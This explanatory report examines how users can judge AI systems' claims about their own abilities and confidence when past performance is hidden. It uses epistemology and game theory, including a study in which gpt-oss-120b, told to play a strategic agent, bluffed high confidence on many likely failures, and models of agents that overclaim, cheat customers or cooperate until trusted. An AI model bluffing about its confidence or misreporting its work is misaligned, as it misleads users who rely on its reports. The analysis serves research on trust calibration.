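# How users can judge what AI systems say about their own abilities when past performance is hidden

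## What users know and do not know about an AI system's past performance

Chatbots, coding assistants and autonomous agents state what they can do, how sure they are of an answer and whether they have finished a job. Users have to decide how much to rely on these statements. Knowing how often similar statements have proved true would help, but users of most everyday systems have no good way to find out.

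Suppose the owner of a small firm has a supplier's contract to sign. She asks an AI assistant whether it can review contracts, and it replies that it is good at reading them. She uploads the forty-page contract and asks whether she can leave the agreement after a year. The assistant answers yes and adds that it is 90% sure. She then asks it to mark every clause that exposes her to unlimited liability, and a few minutes later it reports that it has done so.

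All three replies are self-descriptions, meaning statements by an AI system about its own abilities, reliability, identity, traits or completed work. They call for different evidence. The claim to be good at contracts covers a whole class of tasks, and "good" does not specify a success rate. The 90% applies to a single answer, and she can interpret it only by comparing that answer with others the assistant gave with the same confidence. The report of finished work is already either true or false, and she could check it by reading the contract. But that is the job she wanted to hand over, and she may not recognise an unlimited-liability clause. *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis* (2026) describes the same problem with spreadsheets, where a beginner who cannot evaluate a finished model has to trust its results. A respondent quoted in *What Motivates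 People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (2024) thought that for a non-expert "it would be hard to not believe the incorrect information."

The user must decide about reliance, which means acting on a system's output or handing it a task. Overreliance is doing so when the system's reliability does not warrant it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, also warn of the opposite mistake, in which a user discounts a signal that would have helped her. To avoid both mistakes, she would want the assistant's track record, its history of successes and failures on a given kind of task. She may learn little about its work on a French software licence from a good record on English leases. She may come across a stated accuracy, which is a success rate that the system or its provider claims. Observed accuracy is the rate she has seen for herself. To work it out, she needs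 feedback, which is information about whether a given answer or piece of work was correct.

When users cannot see a system's past performance, its claim "I am good at reading contracts" is what economists call cheap talk. The claim costs nothing to make, nobody can enforce it, and a poor system can make it as easily as a good one. Economists contrast cheap talk with a costly signal, which is evidence of quality that would be more expensive for a poor system or its provider to produce than for a good one.

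### Four ways a record becomes hidden

Some machines supply feedback for free. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a coffee machine set for seven in the morning. If it brews only half the time, its owner notices and her trust drops. A misread termination clause makes no such noise. The correct answer may arrive a year later, when she tries to leave the contract, or never, if she is happy with the supplier and stays. What she does learn is also lopsided. Mistakes that end in a dispute come to light, while mistakes in clauses that nobody invokes look exactly like right answers. A user whose contracts cause no trouble can build up a long and flattering impression from answers that nobody ever checked. (More practice alone may not cure this. Ventura and colleagues had laypeople rate an AI system's verdicts on fifteen skin lesions without showing them the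 correct diagnoses, and found no evidence that their trust came to match the system's performance more closely along the way.)

Suppose she pays a lawyer to check ten of the assistant's answers, and all ten are right. A system that errs one time in ten would still get all ten right about 35% of the time, so her check hardly helps her tell a very good contract reader from a mediocre one. Thousands of other users have run their own contracts through the same assistant, and their combined results might show how reliable it is, but each user sees only their own sessions. Clients of lawyers and builders talk to each other, and what they know of past conduct forms a reputation. AI systems and their providers have reputations too, but these tend to be about the product as a whole, and she needs to know how well the assistant reads supply contracts.

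The provider holds the logs, so it can see how the system answered all its users. It rarely opens them to outsiders, which is reasonable because they contain other people's contracts. Open logs would also be of limited use, because they record questions and answers but usually not outcomes, such as a court ruling, a lawyer's correction or a contract renewed without dispute. So the provider lacks most of the outcomes, and the user knows only her own answers and a few of their outcomes. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, that AI agents log their queries and responses to one another in a standard format that nobody can alter afterwards. That would make disputes easier to reconstruct, but somebody would still have to find out who was right.

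Finally, providers replace or retrain models while the product keeps its name and description, and the product's reliability can change as a result, which is called drift. A lawyer's competence also changes, but usually more gradually. Drift makes delayed feedback less useful, because by the time a contract dispute shows whether the advice was sound, the model that gave it may be gone. Marchal and colleagues propose verifiable credentials that could name the model version behind an agent, and public logs of significant model updates. If providers adopted them, a user would know when her past experience had gone out of date, but not whether the new version reads contracts better or worse than the old one.

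### Calibration, discrimination and overconfidence

A figure such as "90% sure" looks like a small track record attached to the answer. How informative it is depends on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. Of the answers to which a calibrated system assigns 90% confidence, nine in ten are correct. Discrimination is how much higher the system's confidence is on right answers than on wrong ones.

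An assistant that answers 100 questions about contracts, attaches 90% confidence to each answer, and gets 90 right is perfectly calibrated. But it has no discrimination, because its wrong answers carry the same 90% as its right ones, so a user who wants to find the ten errors has to check all 100 answers. Suppose instead that it gets 90 right but attaches 100% to 80 answers, all of them correct, and 50% to the other 20, of which ten are correct. It is still calibrated and its average confidence is still 90%, but all ten errors are now among the 20 answers marked 50%. The user can send those 20 to a lawyer and leave the rest.

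Overconfidence is the amount by which a system's average stated confidence exceeds its actual success rate. If the assistant had said 90% for every answer and got 70% right, its overconfidence would be 20 percentage points. An overconfident system can still discriminate well. If it says 99% when it is right and 95% when it is wrong, a user who has learned this pattern can tell the right answers from the wrong ones, even though the numbers are misleading if taken literally. Marchal and colleagues note in passing that language models tend towards overconfidence.

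A user cannot determine any of these quantities from a single reply. Even if the contract answer turns out to be wrong, the system may still be calibrated, since a calibrated system would get one in ten such answers wrong. Calibration and discrimination are measured over many answers with known outcomes, so a user needs the missing record to judge a stated confidence. An overall accuracy figure also doesn't show whether a particular answer is right. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 32 laypeople about mock-ups of AI systems. One participant, looking at a bird-recognition system with 85% accuracy, wanted to see similar birds and how the system classified them.

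### Goldman's question and his five sources of evidence

People had trouble judging human experts long before AI systems existed. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can justifiably trust one of two experts over the other when they contradict each other and she has no opinions of her own in the field to judge them by. He traces the problem to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman treats it as a different problem when one expert judges another, as when a lawyer compares a second lawyer's answers with her own. A user without legal training who asks an AI assistant about a contract cannot make that comparison. Unlike Goldman's novice, she usually has only one assistant and has to decide whether to rely on it at all.

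Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems can fairly be compared to human experts. For Goldman, an expert has many true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. *Experts or Authorities?* denies that AI systems can be experts because expertise requires understanding. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) answer a related critique by saying that the analogy was never meant to show that AI is an expert, only that it is a potential source of epistemic authority and trust. A master's thesis by DuVall (2026), *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, calls Goldman's criteria outdated for language models but still accepts the models as credible experts in limited circumstances. The user can leave most of this open, because she can ask how often the assistant is right about contracts without assuming that it understands them, just as she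 could ask how often a barometer is right.

Goldman lists five sources of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by other experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

He expects little from arguments taken at face value, since most of the premises are "esoteric", meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. He expects somewhat more from how an expert argues. If one expert rebuts every point and her rival never manages a reply, the novice may infer that the first knows more. He considers quickness and smoothness weaker signs, because well-coached witnesses have them too. This indirect method is close to useless with a language model. It infers knowledge from a good performance because knowledge best explains it, but a model can write fluently about subjects on which it is unreliable.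 Showing the reasoning does not solve this problem, because according to Marchal and colleagues, the step-by-step working that current models write out can be a plausible-sounding explanation for a predetermined answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* also links such displays to users seeing the system as their intellectual superior. An argument is still useful where a layperson can check it, for example by reading clause 14 when the assistant quotes it.

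Agreement carries over badly as well, and Goldman's own arithmetic explains why. Say the assistant answers "yes, you can leave" 80% of the time when that is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Its yes then multiplies the odds in favour by four, and someone who started at even odds should now be 80% sure. A second system, equally good and independent of the first, multiplies the odds by four again and brings her to about 94%. What counts for the second opinion is this ratio:

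P(second agrees | first says yes, and yes is true) ÷ P(second agrees | first says yes, and yes is false)

If the second system repeats the first whether or not the first is right, the ratio is one and its agreement adds no evidence. Goldman gives the example of a guru with slavish followers, whose number does not make the guru more credible. Two AI systems from different companies probably fall between complete dependence and independence, because developers train them on overlapping data. If the second agrees 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, the ratio is 1.5, and the user ends up about 86% confident. Coady's *When experts disagree* rejects Goldman's general principle about non-independent opinions and argues that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Even if Coady is right, a user who counts three chatbots as three independent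 lawyers overcounts by an amount she cannot estimate.

For AI systems, the rough counterparts to credentials are benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions such as LegalBench for legal reasoning, and evaluations by outside specialists. These are weaker evidence than a person's credentials but still useful. Marchal and colleagues complain that current tests of factual accuracy are mostly narrow question sets drawn from fixed collections of text, and a system may have drifted since it earned its score. They also point out that a human expert's credibility depends partly on institutions, such as peer review and penalties for intellectual dishonesty. A benchmark score comes with nothing like the legal profession's power to punish its members.

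Interests are the easiest of the five for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A similar concern applies to AI assistants, because the company that sells an assistant also trained it and gains when users think it capable. But Goldman uses interests to choose between experts when only one is compromised, and all commercial providers share this interest. Users therefore have a reason to discount every assistant's praise of itself, but that doesn't help them choose among assistants.

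That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best source. At first sight they seem closed to her, since scoring past answers takes the expertise she lacks. His solution is that a statement can be out of a layperson's reach at one time and within it at another. In the year 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. On the day itself anyone in the street will know. In the same way a person who cannot repair an air conditioner can see that it runs again after the repair. A series of such successes is hard to put down to luck where the possible answers are many, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of thousands. (By that standard "can I leave after a year?" is a weak test, because a coin would get it right half the time.)

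*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* objects that criteria like Goldman's will not reliably help a doubtful novice reach a better justified judgement, because applying them well takes expertise. The objection is strong against judging experts by their arguments or by whether other experts agree, since the user would have to know things about law or model training that she does not know. It is weaker against counting successes once the outcomes are known. Her difficulty there is more practical, because the outcomes are late, scattered, out of reach or about a model that no longer exists. Goldman concedes that a novice will only occasionally be able to find the record, and he gives the example of a juror, who cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

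He does allow that one person's record can be evidence about someone else's skill. If proven experts train others, the novice may infer that the trainees have comparable skills. Some experts teach better than others, so information about the training is relevant too. Someone who trusts this year's version of an assistant because last year's gave good results is making much the same inference, usually with very little information about how the provider trained the new one.

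## Theory: why a system's claims about itself may carry little information

A user who cannot find a track record can still consider what the assistant says about itself. Economists call such statements cheap talk, and they can be informative when the speaker and listener want the same thing. Two friends who want to have lunch together, for example, can believe each other about the restaurant even though neither can enforce the promise. Claims are harder to trust when the speaker gains from them whether or not they are true. Economists have studied how much information such claims still carry, and two recent papers apply their results to AI agents.

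### What a biased speaker can get across

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who does not. The sender sends a message, the receiver acts on it, and the action affects them both. They looked for equilibria, which are situations where neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour alone. In these, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reveals only which range contains the truth. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof and supplied a correct one, so the result stands.)

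A constructed example shows why a user can't trust an assistant's exact claims about its abilities. Suppose an assistant has an accurate figure for its chance of reading a given contract correctly, and every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The user wants to rely on it exactly as far as that chance warrants, but the assistant's goal is for her to act as if the chance were ten points higher. For each of them, the harm grows with the square of the gap between her actual reliance and the level that serves their goal. If she believed the exact figures it reported, the assistant would add ten points to each, and if she subtracted ten to correct for this, it would add twenty.

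The assistant can credibly send at most two messages, "below 30%" and "above 30%". She takes the first to mean 15% on average and the second to mean 65%. An assistant whose true chance is 30% does best if she acts on 40%, which is midway between the two, so it does equally well with either message. An assistant with a lower chance does better with the lower message, and one with a higher chance does better with the higher message, so she can believe both. If the assistant did best when she overestimated its chance by only five points, it could credibly send up to three messages. If it did best when she overestimated by 25 points or more, she would learn nothing from its messages.

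Saying "90%" instead of "above 30%" would not help the user, because every assistant above the 30% cutoff would say the same. This may partly excuse vague claims like "good at reading contracts", since a moderately biased speaker cannot credibly say much more. But she does not know how large the bias is. A company that sells an assistant gains when people use it and loses when they cancel in disappointment, and outsiders can't easily tell which effect is stronger.

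The model also assumes that the speaker knows the truth and can lie without penalty. Measurements show that AI systems often misjudge themselves even without an incentive to do so. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts cheap talk, in which lying carries no penalty, with models of verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. A provider that published every question and answer from a test would be closer to verifiable disclosure. Users could then ask why a provider had published nothing.

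### Lemons, and agents that advertise their skills

When there are many sellers, hidden quality can also drive the good ones out of the market. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, made this argument using used cars, where the seller knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon") but the buyer does not. Suppose that a reliable contract-reading service costs €80 per contract to run and is worth €100 to a customer, while an unreliable one costs €20 and is worth €30. If half the services are reliable and customers cannot tell which, they will pay at most the average value, €65. Reliable services would lose at least €15 on every contract, so they leave. Customers then realize that only unreliable services remain and pay no more than €30. Customers and reliable services would both have gained from a price between €80 and €100, but the reliable services cannot prove that they are reliable.

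Akerlof also discusses institutions that counteract the problem, such as guarantees, brand names and licences, so real markets need not collapse as the market in his basic model does. The evidence is mixed even for used cars, and the encyclopaedia article *The Market for Lemons* quotes George Hoffer and Michael Pratt, who found economists divided over whether used vehicles form a lemons market. A few honest sellers do not solve the problem by themselves. Streb and Torrens (2012), in *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals*, assumed that some people dislike saying false things, and found that this made trade no more likely unless claims were also traceable.

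Mittal's *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents that delegate work to other AI agents. In its example, a planning agent working on a contract finds another agent in a public registry that advertises summaries of indemnification clauses, and hands over that part of the job. It gets back a tidy summary that is wrong about which party indemnifies which. The planner does not detect the mistake, because the exchange produced no error message and the advertisement had no place for a success rate.

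Mittal compares three common ways for software to describe its skills to a caller: tools under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), "agent cards" under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), and function calling. All three specify how to call a skill, including the inputs it takes. None has a field for how often the result is correct, where accuracy drops, what evidence supports the claim or when the claim expires, so a reliable agent and an unreliable one can publish the same agent card.

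Mittal derives two results from this. The first is that callers cannot use free, unchecked advertisements to tell good agents from poor ones. If some wording persuaded callers that an agent was reliable, poor agents would copy it. Callers would then have to treat all agents as average, and a provider that spent money on making its agent reliable would earn nothing extra for it. In his model, no provider makes that investment, and quality across the market falls to that of the poor agents.

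The second result is that honest advertising benefits an agent only when it would have to spend more to sustain an overclaim than it would gain. Suppose callers send an agent work worth 10 if they think it reliable and 4 if they do not, so a successful overclaim gains 6. A caller might first set a task whose answer she already knows. If a good agent can pass this test without spending anything and a poor one would have to spend 7, the poor agent does better by admitting it is unreliable. If the poor agent could pass by spending 5, it would do so and overclaim. If good agents must also spend something to pass, the amount must be no more than 6 or they will not take the test.

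Besides such test tasks, Mittal proposes signed reports from outside testers, whose tests anyone can rerun, and a shared record of past results. He concedes that none of this works where nobody can construct a checkable task or where agents can switch identities. The firm owner from the previous section is close to the first case, because she doesn't already know the correct reading of any contract and would have to pay a lawyer to provide it.

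The paper reports no new measurements. Its small simulation uses no language model, and Mittal chose the success rates of its good and poor agents (92% and 55%). The simulated market switches from overclaiming to honesty where cost and gain are equal, as his theorem requires. He relies on published benchmarks for the claim that agents are often confidently wrong. The paper therefore shows what would happen if agent markets met its assumptions, but it does not establish whether any existing market has decayed in this way.

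His formal model assumes that every provider knows how good its agent is. That assumption is a poor fit for the failure that worries him most, "confident-wrong", in which an agent honestly reports a mistaken belief about itself. A penalty for overclaiming cannot deter an agent that believes its own claim. It could deter the provider if the provider knows the claim is wrong, but providers often lack the outcome data they would need to know that. A test task exposes a sincere mistake as readily as a lie.

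### The Confidence Game

An advertisement describes a skill in general. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) instead studies the confidence an agent states about a single task, when the agent earns a fee for each task the user gives it.

The user has a task that is worth r to her if it succeeds. She can do it herself with effort e and be sure of success, or delegate it for a smaller fee c, which she pays even if the agent fails. Each task is either easy or hard for the agent, and an able agent finds more tasks easy than a weak one. The agent knows its true chance of success and tells the user either "high confidence" or "low confidence". An honest agent always tells the truth, while a strategic one says whatever earns it the most in fees over two rounds.

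The user knows neither the agent's honesty nor its ability, but she has a probability in mind for each. She has to delegate the task to learn whether the agent would succeed at it.

Her decision follows from a comparison of two payoffs. If p is the chance of success, delegation is worth rp − c to her on average, and her own work is worth r − e. She should delegate when rp − c is greater than r − e, which rearranges to:

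p > 1 − (e − c) ÷ r

The more effort she saves relative to the value of the task, the lower the success rate she can accept.

In a constructed example, the task is worth 10, the user's own effort costs 6 and the fee is 1, so the threshold is 1 − 5/10, or 50%. The agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. Easy tasks make up 80% of the total for an able agent and 30% for a weak one. For now, the assumption is that strategic agents always claim high confidence.

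If she gives even odds on honesty and on ability, then out of 1,000 tasks she expects 550 easy ones and 450 hard ones. Agents make a high claim on all 550 easy tasks and on 225 of the hard ones, because half the hard tasks go to strategic agents. Of these 775 tasks, she can expect 495 successes from the easy ones and 45 from the hard ones. A high claim implies a success rate of 540 in 775, or about 70%, so she should delegate.

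Now suppose she puts only 10% on honesty and 10% on ability. She expects 350 easy tasks and 650 hard ones, and strategic agents claim high confidence on 585 of the hard ones. The 935 high claims bring 432 successes, about 46%, so she should refuse. Doubts about honesty alone or ability alone would not have been enough, as the two middle rows show:

| Chance that the agent is honest | Chance that it is able | Expected success before any claim | Expected success after a high claim | Decision after a high claim |
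|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 59% | 70% | Delegate |
| 10% | 50% | 59% | 60% | Delegate |
| 50% | 10% | 45% | 56% | Delegate |
| 10% | 10% | 45% | 46% | Refuse |

If every agent were honest, a high claim would imply 90% in all four rows. When only one agent in ten is honest, a high claim raises her estimate by less than two percentage points. A low claim is much more informative because, in this example, only honest agents with hard tasks make one. She can therefore believe it and do the work herself.

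### Why strategic agents do not settle on honesty

Arghal and colleagues prove that neither of the two rounds has an equilibrium in which strategic agents always tell the truth. If agents always did, and the user knew it, she would believe every claim of high confidence. An agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence and collect the fee. It would probably fail, but she would assume the task was one of the 10% of easy tasks that fail anyway, and would think no worse of the agent's honesty. If it told the truth instead, it would lose the fee and reveal that it had drawn a hard task, which would lower her opinion of its ability. The agent would therefore do better by lying, because the user trusts it completely.

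The reason is even simpler in the last round, because no later fee is at risk. For the first round, the proof excludes cases that lead to a final-round arrangement that is worse for both sides. If those cases are allowed, truthful reporting can sometimes remain possible, but only when the agent earns exactly the same whichever claim it makes.

How much a strategic agent bluffs in the first round depends on what it would lose from one failure. In the worked example with even odds, a high claim followed by a failure cuts the user's belief in the agent's honesty from 50% to about 12%, and her belief in its ability to about 34%. But after another high claim she would still expect about a 54% chance of success, so she would delegate again. The agent therefore loses nothing by bluffing and should do so on every hard task. A high claim followed by a success raises her belief in the agent's ability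 to about 69% but slightly lowers her belief in its honesty, to 46%, because strategic agents make high claims more often than honest ones.

If she starts at 30% on each quality, she still delegates the first time, expecting about a 58% chance of success. After a failure, the next high claim would imply only a 47% chance, and she would refuse it. A strategic agent with a hard task must now weigh today's fee against an 80% chance of losing tomorrow's. It always bluffs if today's fee counts for more than 0.8 times tomorrow's. A more patient agent bluffs on about 38% of its hard tasks, the rate at which a single failure leaves her indifferent between accepting and refusing the next claim. If it never bluffed, she would attribute failures to bad luck, and bluffing would again carry no risk of losing the next fee.

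In theory, an agent may also show false modesty by claiming low confidence on an easy task. This happens only in equilibria where the user thinks honest agents are a minority and where strategic agents also claim high confidence on some of their hard tasks.

### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model from 2025. They told it whether its chance of success on the current task was 85% or 15%, so a false claim could not come from ignorance of its own ability. The prompt said that the agent was strategic and highly able, that a strategic agent's claims need not be true, and that it should maximise its payoff. The model had to work out what each possible claim would earn in this round and the next before choosing one. The researchers varied how honest and able the user believed the agent to be, and how much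 the first round counted. They collected about 4,000 answers.

The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that its information indicated it would probably fail, and on 98% of those it would probably complete. These figures don't measure how often a model bluffs unprompted, since the prompt assigned it a strategic role and told it to pursue the fee. They do show that it could play that role, though it bluffed less often than the theory recommends. In cases where the only equilibrium was to bluff every time, it did so about 72% of the time. Part of the reason seems to be that it underestimated how likely the user was to accept a high claim. When she was certain to accept, its estimate averaged about 68%, so a model that predicted her response better might bluff more.

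The rate of false high claims ranged from 56%, the headline figure, to 86% across five wordings of the prompt. A provider can set such wording in a system prompt, the standing instructions that users normally never see, so two products built on the same model could differ in how reliable their claims about themselves are.

In a further test, the model had to judge its own chances of being right. It answered graduate-level multiple-choice maths questions from SuperGPQA, once with a plain request for an answer and a confidence figure, and once inside the game. Over 1,088 such pairs, overconfidence rose from 0.096 to 0.192 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average stated confidence rose by only 0.035, while accuracy fell by 0.061. Nearly two thirds of the increase therefore came from worse answers, so it does not show that dishonesty doubled. The drop in accuracy persisted with a shorter prompt, with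 a higher limit on answer length, and without the instruction to reason first.

The loss of discrimination is more serious for a user, who needs discrimination to pick out the answers worth checking. With the plain request, the model's average confidence was 0.285 higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Inside the game, the difference shrank to 0.139, and the model claimed to be 100% sure of more than half of its answers. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%, 87% were correct with the plain request, compared with 74% in the game.

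### What the user loses and what scepticism recovers

Arghal and colleagues estimated how much a user would lose because of such claims. They measured the loss as a share of what she would gain by delegating to a perfectly honest agent instead of doing everything herself. A user who took the model's claims at face value would lose 68% of that gain on average. A sceptical user who knew how often strategic agents bluff, and whose beliefs about agents were right, would still suffer 71% of that loss, or nearly half of the possible gain.

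In the worked example, with 10% odds on honesty and on ability, the user would get 4.0 per task on her own and 5.4 with an honest agent. If she believes every high claim, she gets about 3.6, which is worse than having no agent. If she knows the claims are unreliable, she refuses the agent's help and gets 4.0. But the agent would probably have completed some of the easy tasks she refuses to give it, and she can't tell which tasks those are because it makes the same claim about the hard ones.

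A user who thinks the agent is as likely to be honest as not recovers none of the loss by being sceptical. A high claim still implies a 70% chance of success, so she delegates exactly as a trusting user does, and both get about 5.5, compared with 6.2 from an honest agent. The estimates follow the same pattern, with the share of the loss that no user can recover rising from 59% when the user gives honesty a 10% chance to 95% when she gives it a 90% chance.

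Having more able agents reduces the harm from bluffing but doesn't remove it. If every agent is strategic, a trusting user does worse than she would with no agent unless at least 64% of them are able. Even if all of them are able, she loses 36% of the gain. Scepticism based on wrong beliefs can be worse than trust. When more than 73% of these strategic agents are able, a user who knows about the bluffing but underrates the agents' ability does worse than the trusting user, because she keeps work that she should have handed over.

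The 68% loss is hypothetical, calculated from the model's recorded claims. The calculation assumes that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, which the experiment did not measure, and that weak agents bluff as often as able ones. When the researchers told the model that it was a weak agent, its rate of false high claims was 11 percentage points lower, so the second assumption probably makes the estimate somewhat too high. However, using the prompt that produced the most bluffing would raise the estimated loss to 85%.

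### How far the assumptions match real use

The game lasts two rounds, but many people use an assistant for months. A longer relationship can give an agent more to lose, although the authors argue that the second round can represent all later interactions.

The users in the game were formulas that applied the rules of probability without error and never delegated a task just to learn how the agent would do. A real user might well try an assistant on something unimportant first, and would then know more about it than the users in the game did. But real users may also misread confidence figures or fail to suspect bluffing. The evidence on language models comes only from gpt-oss-120b. Much stronger models have appeared since, and they might bluff more because they understand the game better, or less because their training makes them refuse the role.

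The most important assumption is probably the fee for each delegated task. Many providers sell their assistants by subscription, so they earn nothing directly when an assistant overstates its ability to handle a particular contract. Arghal and colleagues reply that such an incentive can arise without anyone intending it, because developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, and earlier studies found that this can produce flattery and deception. That is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but they did not test it in their experiment, because they wrote the incentive into the prompt.

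In the game, the user has the advantage of seeing at once whether a delegated task succeeded, whereas in everyday life the firm owner may never learn that her assistant misread a clause. This matters for any attempt to change the agent's incentives. If the agent in the worked example earned its fee only when it succeeded, a bluff on a hard task would still bring in a fifth of the fee on average, while the truth would bring in nothing. To make the bluff unprofitable in a single round, the user would have to add a penalty for failure of more than a quarter of the fee.

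That holds if she notices every failure. If she notices only half and pays for the rest as successes, the penalty must exceed 1.5 times the fee, and if she notices only one in ten, it must exceed 11.5 times the fee.

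## Theory: when repeated dealings and reputation make claims more credible

Customers can penalize a provider without a contract by leaving after a failure. If the firm owner drops an assistant because it misread a clause, the provider loses her future fees, and she may warn others. Whether this threat keeps claims honest depends on how much her future business is worth and how likely she is to notice the mistake.

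### What a good name is worth

Suppose a good name earns a provider an extra v in every period. The provider values income in the next period at δ times income today, where δ is below 1 because the provider is impatient and the relationship may end. From the next period onwards, the good name is worth:

δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv ÷ (1 − δ)

An overclaim brings a one-time gain g today. With probability p, users notice the failure and the provider loses its good name for ever. Honesty pays as long as the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

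g ≤ p × δv ÷ (1 − δ)

If v is 1 and δ is 0.9, the name is worth 9, so a provider whose failures always come to light will turn down any gain below 9. If hidden performance means that users notice only one failure in ten, the limit falls to 0.9, even though the name is worth as much as before. The same limit applies to a provider that overclaims in every period until someone catches it. Delay lowers the limit further. If failures come to light ten periods late, it falls from 9 to 3.1 when users eventually notice all of them, and from 0.9 to 0.31 when they notice one in ten.

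The formula leaves out the fact that honest providers also fail sometimes. Suppose honest claims fail 10% of the time and overclaims 80%, and users see every failure and leave after the first. The limit is then about 3.3, compared with 7.2 if honest claims never failed. An honest provider that expects to lose its reputation soon through an honest failure has less reason to protect it, so users who leave after one failure get less honesty.

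The calculation also assumes that nobody knows when the dealings will end. In a known last period, the provider has no future business to lose, so users should ignore its claims. But then its conduct in the period before cannot affect what users believe at the end, so it has no reason to be honest then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (David Kreps and Robert Wilson, 1982) and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, 1982) show how a little doubt about a firm's motives can prevent this. Both papers study an established firm that loses money when it fights new competitors. If competitors see even a small chance that the firm will always fight, an ordinary firm may gain by fighting early on to maintain that belief. Similarly, if users think a provider might be honest by nature, an ordinary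 provider has a reason to behave honestly for a while.

Joel Sobel, who co-developed the cheap-talk model, applied this idea to advice in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). In his model, the receiver does not know whether an adviser is a friend or an enemy. An enemy may tell the truth at first to build trust, then lie when enough is at stake. A good record on small matters is therefore weak evidence about a large one. For example, a provider whose reputation is worth 9 might be honest on a hundred small leases, where overclaiming would gain it 1 each time, and still overclaim on a contract where it would gain 20.

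### Starting again under a new name

These limits assume that a provider cannot escape a bad reputation by changing its name. If it can return under a new name and regain all its business after three periods with none, it loses only about 2.4 instead of 9 when caught. It would then make a false claim whenever the gain was larger than 2.4, even if users noticed every failure.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies this problem for AI agents that sell services and handle their customers' money. Its main example is ERC-8004, a 2025 proposal for public registries of AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain. Customers can attach ratings to an agent's registered identity, but the registry does not establish which person or company is behind it, and registering a new identity can cost little.

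An agent's standing in the model consists of its average rating and the depth of the record behind that rating, which together determine how much business customers entrust to the agent. In each period the agent can serve customers honestly, earning a fee and deciding how much to spend on quality, or it can take a share of what they have entrusted to it. If it takes a share, it either restarts under a new identity with almost no record or keeps its old identity with a lower rating, depending on the version of the model.

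A better standing always makes the agent more valuable to whoever controls it, but does not always make it safer for customers. The agent has more future fees to lose, and it also has more to steal. When ratings change very slowly and the agent has posted no deposit, its temptation to cheat grows with its reputation if:

θ > f ÷ (1 − β)

Here θ is the share of the business the agent could take, f is its fee as a share of the same business, and β is the weight on the next period, like δ above. The paper's standard values are 70% for θ and 6% for f. If β is 0.9, all present and future fees add up to 60% of one period's business, which is less than the 70% the agent could take at once. If β is 0.95, they add up to 120%, and a better reputation makes cheating less attractive.

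With β at 0.9 and the model's standard cost of re-entry, the formula implies that the agent stays honest until its business reaches about 45% of the maximum, and then cheats. A cautious customer who waited for a long and excellent record would therefore arrive when the agent was about to cheat. A deposit can prevent this. If the agent had to put up 10% of the business it handles, lost that money when it cheated, and paid 3% per period to tie it up, cheating would be unprofitable at any level of business. The deposit also has a drawback for customers, because in the model it doesn't lead an honest agent to spend more on quality and may lead it to spend less. A higher rating has the same effect, while a deeper record behind the rating encourages spending on quality.

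Contrary to the usual worry about new identities, an agent with a good enough standing has more reason to cheat if it can keep its damaged name than if it must start again under a new one. One terrible report barely lowers a long average, and the agent keeps its long record, while a new identity would have neither. Gatta and colleagues prove this while holding the value of future business fixed, and their simulations generally agree. But in their model, the agent can't choose whether to restart. A real agent might keep the old name while it is still worth something and drop it when it isn't, which probably weakens the deterrent effect of having to restart.

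The whole analysis makes reputation look more effective by assuming that cheating always damages the agent's standing. That is reasonable for theft, which customers tend to notice, but much less so for a misread clause. The numbers were also chosen rather than measured, and the analysis includes no data from real agent markets.

### When users stop checking

Users partly determine p by how often they check. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) models users who watch a partner closely at first and check less often after enough good rounds. In each round, both sides either cooperate or defect. For example, a sales chatbot cooperates by recommending products that suit the customer and defects by pushing more expensive ones. Each side gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one side defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. Checking what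 the partner did lowers the user's payoff by 0.25.

Tit-for-tat players check every round and copy the partner's last move. Trusting players do the same until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three. They then always cooperate and check at random in one round out of four, returning to tit-for-tat if they catch a defection. Over fifty rounds with a good partner, a tit-for-tat player spends 12.5 on checks and a trusting player about 3.7. However, trusting players are vulnerable to exploiters, who cooperate until they are trusted and then defect.

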